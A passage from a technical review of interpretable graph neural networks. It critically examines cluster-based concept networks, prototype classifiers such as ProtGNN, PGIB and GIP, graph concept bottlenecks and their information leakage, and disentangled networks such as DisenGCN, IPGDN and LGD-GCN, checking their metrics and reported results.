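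The Subgraph Concept Network's advantage over mean pooling may be unrelated to its clusters. Both networks start with the same number of message-passing layers, but the Subgraph Concept Network adds one layer for clustering and then as many again as it started with in each copy. On Grid-House, its node vectors can depend on nodes up to nine edges away, compared with four for the network with mean pooling. It also has many more weights to train.

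The evidence on the use of clusters is clearer. To measure utilisation, Magister and colleagues took the nodes whose membership in a cluster was at least $1/K$ and averaged their memberships. They then averaged the results over all the clusters. A score of 1 means that every cluster has nodes that clearly belong to it. If all the nodes are in one cluster, the score is $1/K$. These are the scores on test graphs:

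| Dataset | Clusters | Subgraph Concept Network | DiffPool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 2 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Grid-House | 4 | 0.91 | 0.25 |
| STARS | 2 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| House-Colour | 4 | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| Mutagenicity | 10 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Reddit-Binary | 10 | 0.51 | 0.10 |

On the four synthetic datasets, DiffPool's scores are exactly what a single cluster would give. Its scores on the other two, Mutagenicity and Reddit-Binary, are less certain because the per-cluster utilisation figures in the appendix average 0.44 and 0.37, well above the 0.19 and 0.10 in the main text. The Subgraph Concept Network still did better on both.

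Magister and colleagues do not say whether they trained the DiffPool networks with the link and entropy losses that Ying and colleagues recommended. If they left these losses out, the comparison would exaggerate DiffPool's tendency to collapse.

A second measure, assignment strength, seems to contain an error. It averages each node's largest membership, and it was 0.66 for the Subgraph Concept Network on Grid. With only two clusters, every node's largest membership is at least 0.5, so the average should lie between the two clusters' strengths, 0.96 and 0.97. The most likely explanation is that the average included padding nodes. DiffPool's score on Grid was also low, at 0.68, although nearly all its nodes had a membership of about 1. Padding would explain both scores if it made up about a third of the nodes. The paper's observation that DiffPool assigns nodes more strongly is therefore hard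 to interpret.

A network could score close to 1 on utilisation by dividing the base graph into arbitrary pieces, as long as each node belonged clearly to one of them, so a high score does not show that the clusters are meaningful. A third measure, subgraph consistency, is the share of nodes that go to the cluster most often used for their node concept. In test graphs, it ranged from 0.67 on Reddit-Binary to 0.89 on House-Colour. It was 0.79 on Grid, where the lowest possible score with two clusters is 0.5. DiffPool scored 1.00 on every dataset, which happens automatically if all the nodes share a cluster.

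The synthetic datasets would have allowed a more direct test, since the researchers knew which nodes belonged to each planted motif. They could have calculated how often a cluster contained a whole grid and little else. Instead, the paper presents selected drawings, which show a grid separated from its base graph, stars separated from their base graph, and a green house motif in its own subgraph.

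### Labels in the scores, not the concepts

Magister and colleagues measured the completeness of the subgraph concepts with decision trees. A tree that received one subgraph concept at a time was right 48% to 57% of the time, depending on the dataset. This is a harsh test, because a subgraph may occur in both classes. They also gave the tree all of a graph's subgraph concepts together, first without the importance scores and then with them. The last column below is for the graph-level concept, which the network computes from the importance scores alone.

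| Dataset | Subgraph concepts (%) | With importance scores (%) | Graph-level concept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 61.60 | 97.60 | 93.55 |
| Grid-House | 57.40 | 82.30 | 69.80 |
| STARS | 76.47 | 98.07 | 89.13 |
| House-Colour | 50.40 | 98.30 | 97.90 |
| Mutagenicity | 56.63 | 76.70 | 72.81 |
| Reddit-Binary | 59.44 | 88.64 | 86.54 |

The paper's text attributes the 97.60% to Grid-House, but its table lists that score under Grid and gives 82.30% for Grid-House. The table is probably right, because the text compares the score with 99.40%, the network's accuracy on Grid.

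On Grid, completeness rises from 61.60% to 97.60% when the tree also receives two importance scores. On House-Colour, the subgraph concepts alone predict the class no better than guessing, and adding the scores raises completeness to 98.30%. Much of the information about the label is therefore missing from the concepts as the tree received them. The high completeness values are also less impressive than they look, because the network's own head predicts the class from the importance scores. A tree given those scores can do well by reproducing the head's predictions, even if it doesn't use the concepts.

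The network calculates each importance score from a subgraph's concept vector, so the scores cannot contain information that the full vectors lack. The tree probably received only the on-off codes, as with the graph-level concepts after mean pooling. If so, the prediction comes from a part of the representation that people cannot inspect.

The importance scores are not easy to interpret either. In the House-Colour drawing, the green house that decides the class had the lowest score, 0.03. In the Grid-House drawing, the subgraph with both motifs scored 0.76, but pieces of the base graph scored between 0.55 and 0.74. The training does not make a high score mean "important". A score affects the classification only if it varies between graphs and the later layers respond to it, so a user would need to check both before drawing conclusions from its size.

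The additional layers also changed where in the network the information was. On STARS, the Subgraph Concept Network's node concepts from step 1 had a completeness of 34.96%, about what guessing among three classes would give. Its node concepts reached 61.54% after the separate message passing for each cluster. In the network with mean pooling, the concepts equivalent to those from step 1 scored 47.79%. Examining only the step 1 concepts would therefore reveal very little about how the Subgraph Concept Network classifies these graphs.

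For whole graphs, the Subgraph Concept Network had higher completeness than mean pooling on all six datasets. DiffPool used its clusters poorly, yet it matched the Subgraph Concept Network on House-Colour and beat it on STARS, Mutagenicity and Reddit-Binary. GIP is even stronger evidence against relying on completeness. When Magister and colleagues treated GIP's similarity scores as graph-level concepts, completeness on Grid was 99.80%, but they could not find a grid in any of its learned prototypes. They acknowledge that their settings for GIP may have been unsuitable.

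Neither the paper nor its appendix includes an ablation, which would retrain the network with one loss removed at a time. The paper also does not state the weights of the four losses. The comparison with DiffPool changes the architecture as well as the losses, so it does not show which change improved the use of clusters. The utilisation loss is the most plausible cause because it directly rewards equal use, but the negative part of the connectivity loss or the separate copies of the graph could also have prevented collapse. An ablation, and training DiffPool with all four losses, would help to separate these explanations.

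## Losses that use prototypes or named concepts

A linear head can compensate for stretching of the latent space, so the classification loss leaves the distances between graph embeddings largely undetermined. Prototypes and named concepts constrain these distances by giving the space reference points. A prototype is a learned vector that represents a typical piece of a graph, and the network classifies a new graph by its similarity to each prototype. A named concept is a substructure selected before training, and the network is trained to predict how prominent it is in each graph.

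Both approaches classify about as accurately as ordinary networks. There is much less evidence that the prototypes and concept scores explain the classifications.

### Classifying by distance

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *ProtGNN*, kept an ordinary graph network up to the pooling step and replaced its head. Each class has a fixed number of prototypes, which are vectors of the same length as the graph embedding $h$. The similarity between $h$ and a prototype $p$ is

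$$\mathrm{sim}(p,h)=\log\frac{\|p-h\|^2+1}{\|p-h\|^2+\epsilon},\qquad \epsilon=0.0001$$

The similarity is 9.21 if the two coincide, 0.69 at a distance of 1, and close to zero when they are far apart. A linear layer converts the similarities into class scores. The weight between each prototype and its own class starts at 1 and all other weights start at 0, but training can change them.

Three auxiliary objectives shape the space:

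$$L=L_{\text{CE}}+0.10\,L_{\text{cluster}}+0.05\,L_{\text{separation}}+0.01\,L_{\text{diversity}}$$

$$L_{\text{cluster}}=\frac1n\sum_i\min_{p\in P_{y_i}}\|h_i-p\|^2,\qquad L_{\text{separation}}=-\frac1n\sum_i\min_{p\notin P_{y_i}}\|h_i-p\|^2$$

$$L_{\text{diversity}}=\sum_c\ \sum_{p\neq p'\in P_c}\max\big(0,\ \cos(p,p')-0.3\big)$$

Here $P_c$ is the set of prototypes for class $c$. The cluster loss pulls each graph towards the nearest prototype of its own class, and the separation loss pushes it away from the nearest prototype of any other class. The diversity loss penalises prototypes of the same class that point in similar directions. Without it, some prototypes became almost identical.

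For example, suppose a mutagenic molecule has the graph embedding (2, 1), and there are two prototypes per class.

| Prototype | Class | Squared distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | Mutagenic | 1 | 0.693 |
| (1, 3) | Mutagenic | 5 | 0.182 |
| (−3, 1) | Non-mutagenic | 25 | 0.039 |
| (0, −2) | Non-mutagenic | 13 | 0.074 |

With the initial weights, the molecule scores 0.875 for "mutagenic" and 0.113 for "non-mutagenic", which gives a probability of 0.68 and a cross-entropy loss of 0.38. The cluster loss is 1 and the separation loss is −13. The mutagenic prototypes have a cosine similarity of 0.6, so the diversity loss is 0.6, counting the pair in both orders. The weighted total is 0.38 + 0.10 − 0.65 + 0.006 = −0.16. If the molecule moved to (3, 1), the probability would exceed 0.999 and the total would fall to −0.89.

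The separation loss has no lower limit. If two classes move apart and their prototypes move with them, the cluster loss stays the same and the total loss keeps falling. Training therefore favours compact, distant classes even after the network classifies every graph correctly. K-means should find such classes easily, but the clusters may only reproduce the class labels.

The number of prototypes affects which differences within a class remain after training. In the earlier example of molecules at (±1, ±10), the second coordinate reflected a property irrelevant to the label. With one prototype per class, at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the cluster loss would be 100, and training could reduce it by shrinking the irrelevant coordinate. With two per class, the prototypes could be located exactly at the four groups, which would make the cluster loss zero. A user would then see two prototypes for mutagenic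 molecules that differ only in the irrelevant property.

### Turning a prototype into a drawing

A learned prototype is just a list of numbers, so ProtGNN regularly replaces it with the embedding of a real subgraph:

$$p\leftarrow\arg\min_{\tilde h\in\mathcal H_c}\|\tilde h-p\|$$

The set $\mathcal H_c$ contains the embeddings of subgraphs from training graphs of the prototype's class. There are too many subgraphs to check them all, so a tree search removes nodes step by step and looks for a small connected subgraph close to the prototype. After epoch 100, the network repeats this projection every 50 epochs.

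Projection lets us draw the prototype, but the network still compares a small piece with a whole graph. In the nitromethane example, sum pooling gave the molecule the embedding (6, 10, 12). The same arithmetic gives (0, 7, 10) for its NO2 group alone. The squared distance between them is 49 and the similarity is only 0.02, even though the molecule contains the group. Training can bring the two embeddings closer, but the other atoms in the molecule still affect the comparison.

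An extended version, ProtGNN+, addresses this by selecting the part of the input most similar to each prototype. Zhang and colleagues proved that this selection leaves a correct classification unchanged if certain conditions hold. One condition, with five prototypes per class, is that the two highest class scores differ by at least 6.9. With two classes, a gap of 6.9 corresponds to a probability of about 99.9% for the predicted class. Another condition is that the graph lies within a distance of 1 of every prototype of its class, which is hard to meet when the prototypes are diverse.

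Zhang and colleagues tested ProtGNN on five datasets with three types of network. Its average accuracy was higher than the ordinary network's in 12 of the 15 comparisons, but each average came from only three runs. On the two datasets where they varied the number of prototypes, accuracy rose steeply up to about five per class and then levelled off.

The evidence for ProtGNN's interpretability consists mainly of drawings and a t-SNE plot. Zhang and colleagues describe the explanations as always faithful because the network uses the similarities in its calculation. That holds for the similarities, but it doesn't establish which part of a drawing matters. On the 188-molecule version of MUTAG, they counted both carbon rings and NO2 groups as evidence that the prototypes were sensible. Seo, Kim and Park (2023), in *Interpretable Prototype-based Graph Information Bottleneck*, treated the rings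 as irrelevant and criticised ProtGNN for including them, although both papers cite the same 1991 chemical study.

### Selecting the subgraph before comparing it

Seo and colleagues' network, PGIB, tries to remove irrelevant nodes before it compares a graph with the prototypes. It is based on the information bottleneck, which seeks a subgraph $G_{\text{sub}}$ that is informative about the label $Y$ but contains little else from the graph $G$:

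$$\min_{G_{\text{sub}}}\ -I(Y;G_{\text{sub}})+\beta\,I(G;G_{\text{sub}})$$

The mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In practice, the network calculates a probability $p_i$ of keeping each node. It then keeps the node's embedding $h_i$ with that probability and otherwise replaces it with random noise:

$$z_i=\lambda_i h_i+(1-\lambda_i)\,\eta_i,\qquad \lambda_i\sim\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_i)$$

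The noise $\eta_i$ has the same mean and variance as the node embeddings. One auxiliary objective limits the information that gets through, another ties the prototypes to the selected subgraphs, and a third encourages the selected nodes to be connected. PGIB starts with seven prototypes per class and repeatedly merges those that give similar scores across the training set.

Over ten runs, the better version of PGIB was 3.7 to 5.0 percentage points more accurate than ProtGNN on four datasets. The choice of pooling made a larger difference on some of them. On PROTEINS, accuracy was 77.5% with maximum pooling, 68.4% with mean pooling and 66.1% with sum pooling. Sum pooling makes distances depend on graph size, which may be one reason it did badly.

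PGIB could also classify a graph without using its prototypes, because its final layer receives the embedding of the selected subgraph as well as the similarities to the prototypes. Seo and colleagues explain a prediction by multiplying each similarity by its weight and adding up the "points" for each class, but these points omit the embedding's direct contribution. Their ablation removed individual losses and the merging step, but did not remove the embedding from the final layer's input.

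Another test checked whether the selected nodes were enough to reproduce correct predictions. The researchers kept the half of each molecule's nodes with the highest $p_i$. Even in the best version, accuracy was 38 to 54 points lower than on the whole molecule, depending on the property predicted. Keeping only the other half lowered it by 64 to 80 points. The selected half was therefore more useful, but much of the information the network needed was missing or no longer usable. Part of the loss may have occurred because incomplete molecules differ from those the network was trained on.

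### Prototypes that are graphs

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Global Interactive Patterns across Graphs*, made the prototypes themselves small graphs. Their method, GIP, first compresses each input by grouping its nodes. One loss discourages edges between groups:

$$L_{\text{group}}=\frac1K\,\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\frac{S^{\top}(D-A)S}{S^{\top}DS}\right)$$

Here $S$ holds the nodes' memberships in $K$ groups, $A$ is the adjacency matrix, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix of each node's number of neighbours. A second loss prevents all the nodes from joining one group. It is the same collapse penalty that Tsitsulin and colleagues used with modularity.

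Each prototype has learned node features, and a small neural network calculates its edges from pairs of these features. GIP compares a prototype with the compressed input using a random-walk kernel, which counts the walks they have in common, weighted by how similar the nodes are.

Drawing such a prototype requires no projection, but each of its nodes represents a whole group and has features from the latent space rather than atom types. The drawing therefore shows how the groups are connected but not what they contain.

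GIP's main auxiliary objective for prototypes is

$$L_{\text{proto}}=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big[\frac1{\gamma_1}\log\Big(1+\sum_{P\in\text{own}}e^{\gamma_1(d_{mP}-\lambda)}\Big)+\frac1{\gamma_2}\log\Big(1+\sum_{P\in\text{other}}e^{-\gamma_2(d_{mP}-\lambda)}\Big)\Big]$$

where $d_{mP}$ is the distance between graph $m$ and prototype $P$ according to the kernel. The penalty for other classes fades once the distance exceeds $\lambda$, so there is little reward for moving classes ever further apart. The part for the graph's own class depends most on the farthest prototype, whereas ProtGNN uses only the nearest. If a class contains two different motifs, GIP therefore pulls each graph towards the prototypes for both, which works against its separate diversity loss.

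Wang and colleagues designed the GraphCycle dataset, in which the label depends on whether several random communities are joined in a ring. GIP was 82.5% accurate, compared with 81.2% for a GCN, and its drawings resembled the intended arrangements. Its explanations scored 0.893 for similarity to the true pattern, and ProtGNN's scored 0.636. But this comparison favours GIP, because similarity was measured with a normalised random-walk kernel close to the one GIP uses in training.

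Wang and colleagues also assigned each graph to its nearest prototype and calculated silhouette scores. GIP scored between 0.28 and 0.79 on seven datasets and beat ProtGNN on every one. These scores are a poor guide to classification accuracy, since GIP scored 0.58 on ENZYMES with 61% accuracy and 0.28 on D&D with 80% accuracy. Accurate classification does not guarantee readable prototypes either. GIP was perfectly accurate on the Grid dataset, but Magister and colleagues found no grid in its prototypes.

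### A vocabulary of graph concepts

Niu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Combinatorial Reasoning of GNNs via Graph Concept Bottleneck Layer*, replaced learned prototypes with substructures they could list in advance. Their concepts are WL-subtrees, the neighbourhood patterns used in the Weisfeiler-Lehman test. A subtree of height 1 records a node's type and the types of its neighbours. For example, nitromethane has one carbon next to a nitrogen, one nitrogen next to a carbon and two oxygens, and two oxygens that are each next to a nitrogen. A subtree of height 2 adds the neighbours' neighbours, and so on.

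The method lists every distinct subtree in the dataset and ranks them by information gain, which is the reduction in uncertainty about the class from knowing how often a subtree occurs:

$$IG(T)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid x_T)$$

Here $H$ is entropy and $x_T$ is the number of times subtree $T$ occurs in a graph. If a subtree occurs in 40 of 50 mutagenic molecules and 10 of 50 others, at most once per molecule, the gain is 0.28 bits out of a possible 1. Niu and colleagues kept the best 64 subtrees for each layer of their GIN. With four layers, this gives up to 256 concepts.

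The network then needs a target score for each concept. The basic version uses the cosine between a graph's list of subtree counts and a vector that represents the concept alone, which simplifies to

$$c_T=\frac{x_T}{\sqrt{\sum_{T'}x_{T'}^2}}$$

The sum is over all subtrees of the same height, including those that were not selected, so the score depends on the rest of the molecule. The nitrogen in the NO2 group scores $1/\sqrt6=0.41$ in nitromethane and $1/\sqrt{31}=0.18$ in nitrobenzene, where the same group is attached to a six-carbon ring. Both molecules contain one NO2 group, so the score measures relative frequency and has the same dilution problem as mean pooling.

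A second version uses a small language model to learn a vector for each subtree, treating subtrees as words and graphs as sentences. This lets related subtrees have similar scores. A graph can also score high for a concept it doesn't contain, if that concept often occurs alongside concepts the graph does contain.

The training loss combines three terms:

$$L=\lambda_c\,\frac1n\sum_i\|\hat c_i-c_i\|^2+L_{\text{CE}}+\lambda_r\|W\|_1$$

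The first term, the concept loss, pushes the network's predicted scores $\hat c_i$ towards the targets $c_i$. A linear classifier with weights $W$ predicts the class from $\hat c_i$ alone, and the last term encourages most of its weights to be zero. A user can then see how much each concept contributes to each class. For new graphs, the network predicts the scores itself.

### Results for the concept bottleneck

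Niu and colleagues tested classification accuracy on ten datasets, and the version with learned concept vectors was the most accurate outright on six. The table shows the four datasets on which they also tried randomly chosen concepts. DHFR and COX2 contain drug-like molecules, and IMDB-M contains social networks. The WL kernel is an older method that compares graphs directly by their subtree counts.

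| Dataset | GIN (%) | WL kernel (%) | Basic bottleneck (%) | Learned concept vectors (%) | Same, random concepts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 89.4 | 87.4 | 93.5 | 93.6 | 92.5 |
| COX2 | 81.6 | 81.2 | 84.3 | 85.9 | 85.0 |
| DHFR | 82.6 | 82.4 | 85.7 | 86.1 | 85.7 |
| IMDB-M | 50.9 | 48.4 | 52.5 | 53.1 | 53.0 |

The improvement over GIN may not come from the bottleneck. Niu and colleagues tuned the training settings for their own network but used default settings for the others. Their network also had extra connections between layers.

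The bottleneck model's reported gains were larger on two datasets where one class is rare, with AUC scores of 0.888 and 0.862, compared with 0.846 and 0.806 for GIN. The accompanying proof that a bottleneck must do better in such cases is unconvincing, because it implies that an ordinary network would give the two classes almost indistinguishable scores. That would mean an AUC near 0.5, far below GIN's results.

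To test interpretability, Niu and colleagues used two molecular datasets, Solubility and Benzene, in which the atoms that matter are annotated. They took the two concepts with the highest information gain and marked the atoms where these occur. The AUC for identifying the annotated atoms was 0.912 on Solubility and 0.836 on Benzene, compared with 0.805 and 0.753 for the best competing method. The selection doesn't use the trained network, and both versions of the bottleneck have identical scores. The test therefore shows that information gain can find relevant substructures, but it doesn't show that the network relies on them.

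Interventions provide more direct evidence. On DHFR, editing the predicted concept scores of misclassified molecules corrected 12 of them and raised accuracy from 85.7% to 87.3%. These figures imply roughly 107 errors in total, so about one in nine disappeared. In the other version, the researchers changed the classifier's weights for two concepts that they had matched to known drug structures, a purine ring and a pteridine ring:

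| Concepts changed | Errors corrected | New errors | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purine ring | 11 | 6 | 5 |
| Pteridine ring | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Both | 15 | 8 | 7 |

Niu and colleagues' figures contradict their claim that changing both concepts did better than the sum of the separate changes, from which they concluded that the two concepts work together. The separate corrections add up to 19 and the separate net gains to 8. The researchers also calculated the new weights from misclassified molecules whose true labels they knew, so the gains may not carry over to new molecules.

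### Choosing a number or a vocabulary

Prototype methods don't require users to know the relevant motifs, but users do have to choose how many prototypes each class gets. Magister and colleagues call this a common drawback. PGIB reduces the problem by merging prototypes, although the user still has to choose the starting number and how many pairs to merge.

A prototype may also match the label without revealing the rule behind it. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) proves, under idealised assumptions, that networks trained to extract explanatory subgraphs find "trivial explanations", which contain just enough of the graph to reproduce the prediction. Suppose one classifier accepts every molecule with an NO2 group, and another accepts only those that also lack a carboxyl group. For a molecule that both accept, the NO2 group alone reproduces both predictions, so a drawing of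 it would not show that the second classifier also checks for the absence of a carboxyl group. A prototype drawn as an NO2 group would have the same limitation, although the proof does not cover prototypes.

Named concepts don't have to be interpreted after training, but they can miss patterns outside the vocabulary. A carbon between two other carbons has the same subtree of height 1 in a ring as in the middle of a chain. Taller subtrees can separate rings from short chains, but "ring" is never a concept. Ranking concepts individually can also leave out useful ones. If a graph belongs to the positive class when it contains exactly one of two motifs, and all four combinations of presence and absence are equally common, knowing whether one motif is present gives no information about the class.

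### Leakage

When the vocabulary is missing something the task requires, the network can still lower its classification loss by encoding the missing information in small errors in the concept scores. This is called leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one form, task leakage, as a predicted concept $\hat C_i$ carrying more information about the label than the true concept $C_i$:

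$$I(\hat C_i;Y)>I(C_i;Y)$$

A second form, inter-concept leakage, occurs when predicted concepts carry more information about each other than the true ones do. The paper also counts bypasses, such as PGIB's direct route from the subgraph to the final layer, as a source of leakage.

In a classic example, which *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) attributes to Mahinpei and colleagues, a classifier must decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even using only two concepts, "is a three" and "is a four". True yes-or-no values would allow about 60% accuracy, because the other eight digits all have the values (no, no) and half of them are odd. Continuous scores can give the classifier more information if, for example, a seven looks slightly more like a three than an eight does.

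The errors can be so small that every concept score still looks accurate. Suppose two graphs from different classes have identical true scores for 256 concepts, and each concept has a weight of 1 or −1 in the difference between the class scores. The network shifts each concept score by 0.02 in whichever direction favours the correct class. Together, these shifts change the difference between the class scores by 5.12, which gives the correct class a probability of 99.4%. For each graph, the concept loss rises by only 0.10, while cross-entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.006.

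For this reason, concept accuracy can't rule out leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) instead trains one linear classifier on the true concepts and another on the predicted ones, starting with the concepts least correlated with the label. If the classifier trained on predicted concepts performs better, those concepts must contain information that the true concepts lack. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) measures both forms of leakage with mutual information, and presents pairs of models with similar evaluation scores but different amounts of leakage.

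A low leakage score can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four concept models for images and found task-leakage scores of 0.052, 0.098, 0.108 and 0.002. The last model scored near zero because it predicted the label from the image instead of from its concepts. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) lists proposed causes of leakage, including a bottleneck too small for the input and entangled concepts.

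Niu and colleagues did not test their graph bottleneck for leakage, but replacing the selected concepts with random ones reduced accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.1 points, which is consistent with leakage. The predicted scores for the random subtrees might carry information that the true scores lack, or the subtrees might be informative enough in combination without any leakage.

The basic bottleneck was more accurate than the WL kernel on all ten datasets, by 0.9 to 12.5 points, even though the kernel uses the true counts of all subtrees. This is also suggestive, but better training settings or the removal of uninformative subtrees could explain it too.

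Leakage would be easier to test directly on graphs than on images, because a program can count subtrees exactly and no person has to label the concepts. Researchers could train the same sparse linear classifier once on the true scores and once on the network's predicted scores, then compare the two on held-out graphs. If the classifier trained on predicted scores did better, that would indicate leakage.

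## Losses that separate latent factors

Other methods divide each embedding into blocks and try to make each block represent one latent factor, such as one reason nodes are connected. If this works, clusters should be easier to interpret, because a researcher can cluster each block separately instead of looking for every combination of factors. Separate blocks would also rule out superposition between factors in different blocks. Mean, sum and maximum pooling work coordinate by coordinate, so the graph embedding keeps the blocks of the node embeddings.

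Most of these methods classify slightly better than the networks they extend, but it is much less certain that their blocks hold separate factors. In the most direct test, which used graphs with known factors, a given block matched the same factor only about half the time. Most of the other evidence is correlation plots and accuracy gains, which cannot show what a block represents.

### Sorting a node's neighbours

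*Disentangled Graph Convolutional Networks* (Ma, Cui and colleagues, 2019) introduced DisenGCN, a network for classifying nodes. It assumes that each edge has one main cause. In a social network, for example, two people might know each other through work or school. Each layer has one channel per factor, and a procedure called neighbourhood routing determines how much each neighbour contributes to each channel.

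Channel $k$ first projects the features $x_i$ of a node $u$ and of its neighbours, and scales the results to length 1:

$$z_{i,k}=\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(W_k^{\top}x_i+b_k)}{\|\mathrm{ReLU}(W_k^{\top}x_i+b_k)\|}$$

The channel's output $c_k$ starts at $z_{u,k}$. Routing then repeats two steps:

$$p_{v,k}=\frac{\exp(z_{v,k}^{\top}c_k/\tau)}{\sum_{k'}\exp(z_{v,k'}^{\top}c_{k'}/\tau)},\qquad c_k\leftarrow\frac{z_{u,k}+\sum_v p_{v,k}\,z_{v,k}}{\big\|z_{u,k}+\sum_v p_{v,k}\,z_{v,k}\big\|}$$

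The first step estimates the probability $p_{v,k}$ that factor $k$ explains the edge between $u$ and its neighbour $v$. The second step moves the channel's output towards the neighbours that probably belong to that channel. A lower $\tau$ concentrates each neighbour's probability on fewer factors.

Suppose node $u$ has three neighbours, A, B and C, and the network has one channel for work and one for school. The vector for $u$ is (1, 0) in both channels, and $\tau$ is 0.1.

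| Neighbour | Work vector | School vector | Probability of work, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1) | Over 0.99 | Over 0.99 | Over 0.99 |
| B | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| C | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | Under 0.01 | Under 0.01 | Under 0.01 |

In round 1, A resembles $u$ only in the work channel, and C only in the school channel. B is equally similar to $u$ in both, so its probability of work is 0.50. The outputs then move to (0.90, 0.43) for work and (0.99, 0.17) for school. The work output is now closer to A's work vector, which is similar to B's. B's dot product is therefore 0.89 with the work output and 0.73 with the school output, which raises its probability of work to 0.83. With more rounds, this probability levels off just above 0.95.

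After three rounds, the outputs are (0.87, 0.50) and (1.00, 0.03). The layer joins them into one vector with a work block and a school block. Ma and colleagues proved that this procedure converges if the projections stay fixed, but the groups it settles on may not correspond to the real causes of the edges.

Ma and colleagues set $\tau$ to 1 in their experiments, although they noted that a value such as 0.1 should be easier to interpret. A value of 1 makes the sorting very soft. Because of the ReLU, every dot product lies between 0 and 1, so with $K$ channels no probability can exceed $e/(e+K-1)$, which is 73% with two channels and 28% with eight. In the example, the three probabilities of work would settle at about 0.65, 0.52 and 0.41, so every neighbour would contribute substantially to each channel.

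DisenGCN has no auxiliary objective. Ma and colleagues expected the channels to stay different because they receive different neighbours. To test this, they generated between 4 and 16 random graphs, one for each factor, on the same 1,000 nodes. Each graph divided the nodes into 16 communities in its own way, and the edges of all the graphs were combined. The network had to predict every community each node belonged to. With four factors, DisenGCN scored an F1 of 93.8, compared with 78.8 for a GCN. With 16 factors, the scores were 22.0 and 16.4.

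Ma and colleagues plotted the correlations among the 64 coordinates of the node embeddings for a graph with eight factors. They found eight groups of correlated coordinates and inferred that the channels probably captured mutually exclusive information. Some of this pattern may come from the architecture, because all the coordinates in a block share the same routing probabilities and scaling. The plot also doesn't show which factor, if any, each block represents. Since they knew the factors, they could have used a linear probe on each block to test whether it predicted the communities from one random graph but not from the others.

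### Penalising dependence between blocks

DisenGCN's blocks may still overlap in meaning. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Independence Promoted Graph Disentangled Networks*, gave the example of roommates and classmates in a network where every roommate is also a classmate. Their network, IPGDN, keeps neighbourhood routing and adds a penalty based on the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). For $n$ paired observations of two quantities, HSIC is

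$$\mathrm{HSIC}=\frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(K R S R)$$

Entry $(p,q)$ of $K$ is the similarity of observations $p$ and $q$ in the first quantity, and the same entry of $S$ is their similarity in the second. The matrix $R$ subtracts averages. HSIC is high if pairs that are similar in one quantity also tend to be similar in the other. With a suitable similarity function, such as a Gaussian, HSIC can detect any kind of dependence. Liu and colleagues used the plain product of two values, which they acknowledged detects only linear relationships.

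A larger problem is what counts as an observation. To test whether two blocks are independent, one would normally compare them across many nodes. As the paper writes the penalty, however, the observations are the coordinates within the blocks of a single node. With the product as the similarity function, the formula simplifies to

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(e_i,e_j)=\Big(\frac{1}{d-1}\sum_{p=1}^{d}(e_{i,p}-\bar e_i)(e_{j,p}-\bar e_j)\Big)^2$$

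where $e_i$ and $e_j$ are two blocks with $d$ coordinates each, and $\bar e_i$ and $\bar e_j$ are the averages of those coordinates. This is the squared covariance between the coordinates of the two blocks, paired by position.

The penalty can therefore be zero even if the blocks are completely dependent. Suppose half the nodes have (1,1,0,0) in the first block and (1,0,1,0) in the second, and the rest have (0,0,1,1) and (0,1,0,1). Each block then determines the other, but the penalty is zero for every node. Conversely, if every node had (1,0,0,0) in both blocks, neither block would carry any information, but the penalty would be positive.

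On the citation networks Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, IPGDN classified nodes 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points more accurately than DisenGCN. In their text, Liu and colleagues report gains of 0.9 to 1.7 points, which their own results do not support. K-means clusters of IPGDN's node embeddings also matched the papers' topics slightly better. On Cora, normalised mutual information (NMI) between the clusters and topics rose from 58.4 to 59.2 out of 100. Accuracy fell sharply when Liu and colleagues gave the independence penalty too much weight. They did not measure the dependence between blocks or compare the blocks with known factors, so they inferred the benefit of independence from the small improvements in accuracy and clustering.

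### Keeping the blocks apart

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *LGD-GCN*, found evidence that DisenGCN's channels lacked a consistent meaning across a graph. They built synthetic graphs with four factors, in nearly the same way as Ma and colleagues. In a t-SNE plot of all the nodes' blocks, coloured by channel, the four colours were mixed together. DisenGCN's lead over a GCN also depended on large neighbourhoods, shrinking from 4.6 points to 1.2 as the average number of neighbours fell from 40 to 6.

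LGD-GCN adds two auxiliary objectives. The first models the blocks from each channel $m$ as a normal distribution with mean $\mu_m$ and covariance $\Sigma_m$, and pulls each node's block $z_{i,m}$ towards the mean:

$$L_{\text{space}}=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}(z_{i,m}-\mu_m)^{\top}\Sigma_m^{-1}(z_{i,m}-\mu_m),\qquad L_{\text{div}}=-\log\det(F_i^{\top}F_i)$$

The second loss discourages the distributions from overlapping. Column $m$ of $F_i$ lists how likely block $m$ is under each of the $M$ distributions, with the column scaled to length 1. If each block fits only its own distribution, the columns are perpendicular and the loss is 0. If there are two channels and their columns have a cosine similarity of 0.8, the determinant is $1-0.8^2=0.36$ and the loss is 1.02. If two columns are identical, the loss is infinite.

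LGD-GCN's t-SNE plot showed four compact, separate groups. The losses directly reward this pattern, and t-SNE can exaggerate separation, so the plot is weak evidence that the network found the four factors. On these graphs, LGD-GCN had an F1 score of 87.2, compared with 84.1 for DisenGCN. Again, the researchers knew the factors but scored only the predicted communities.

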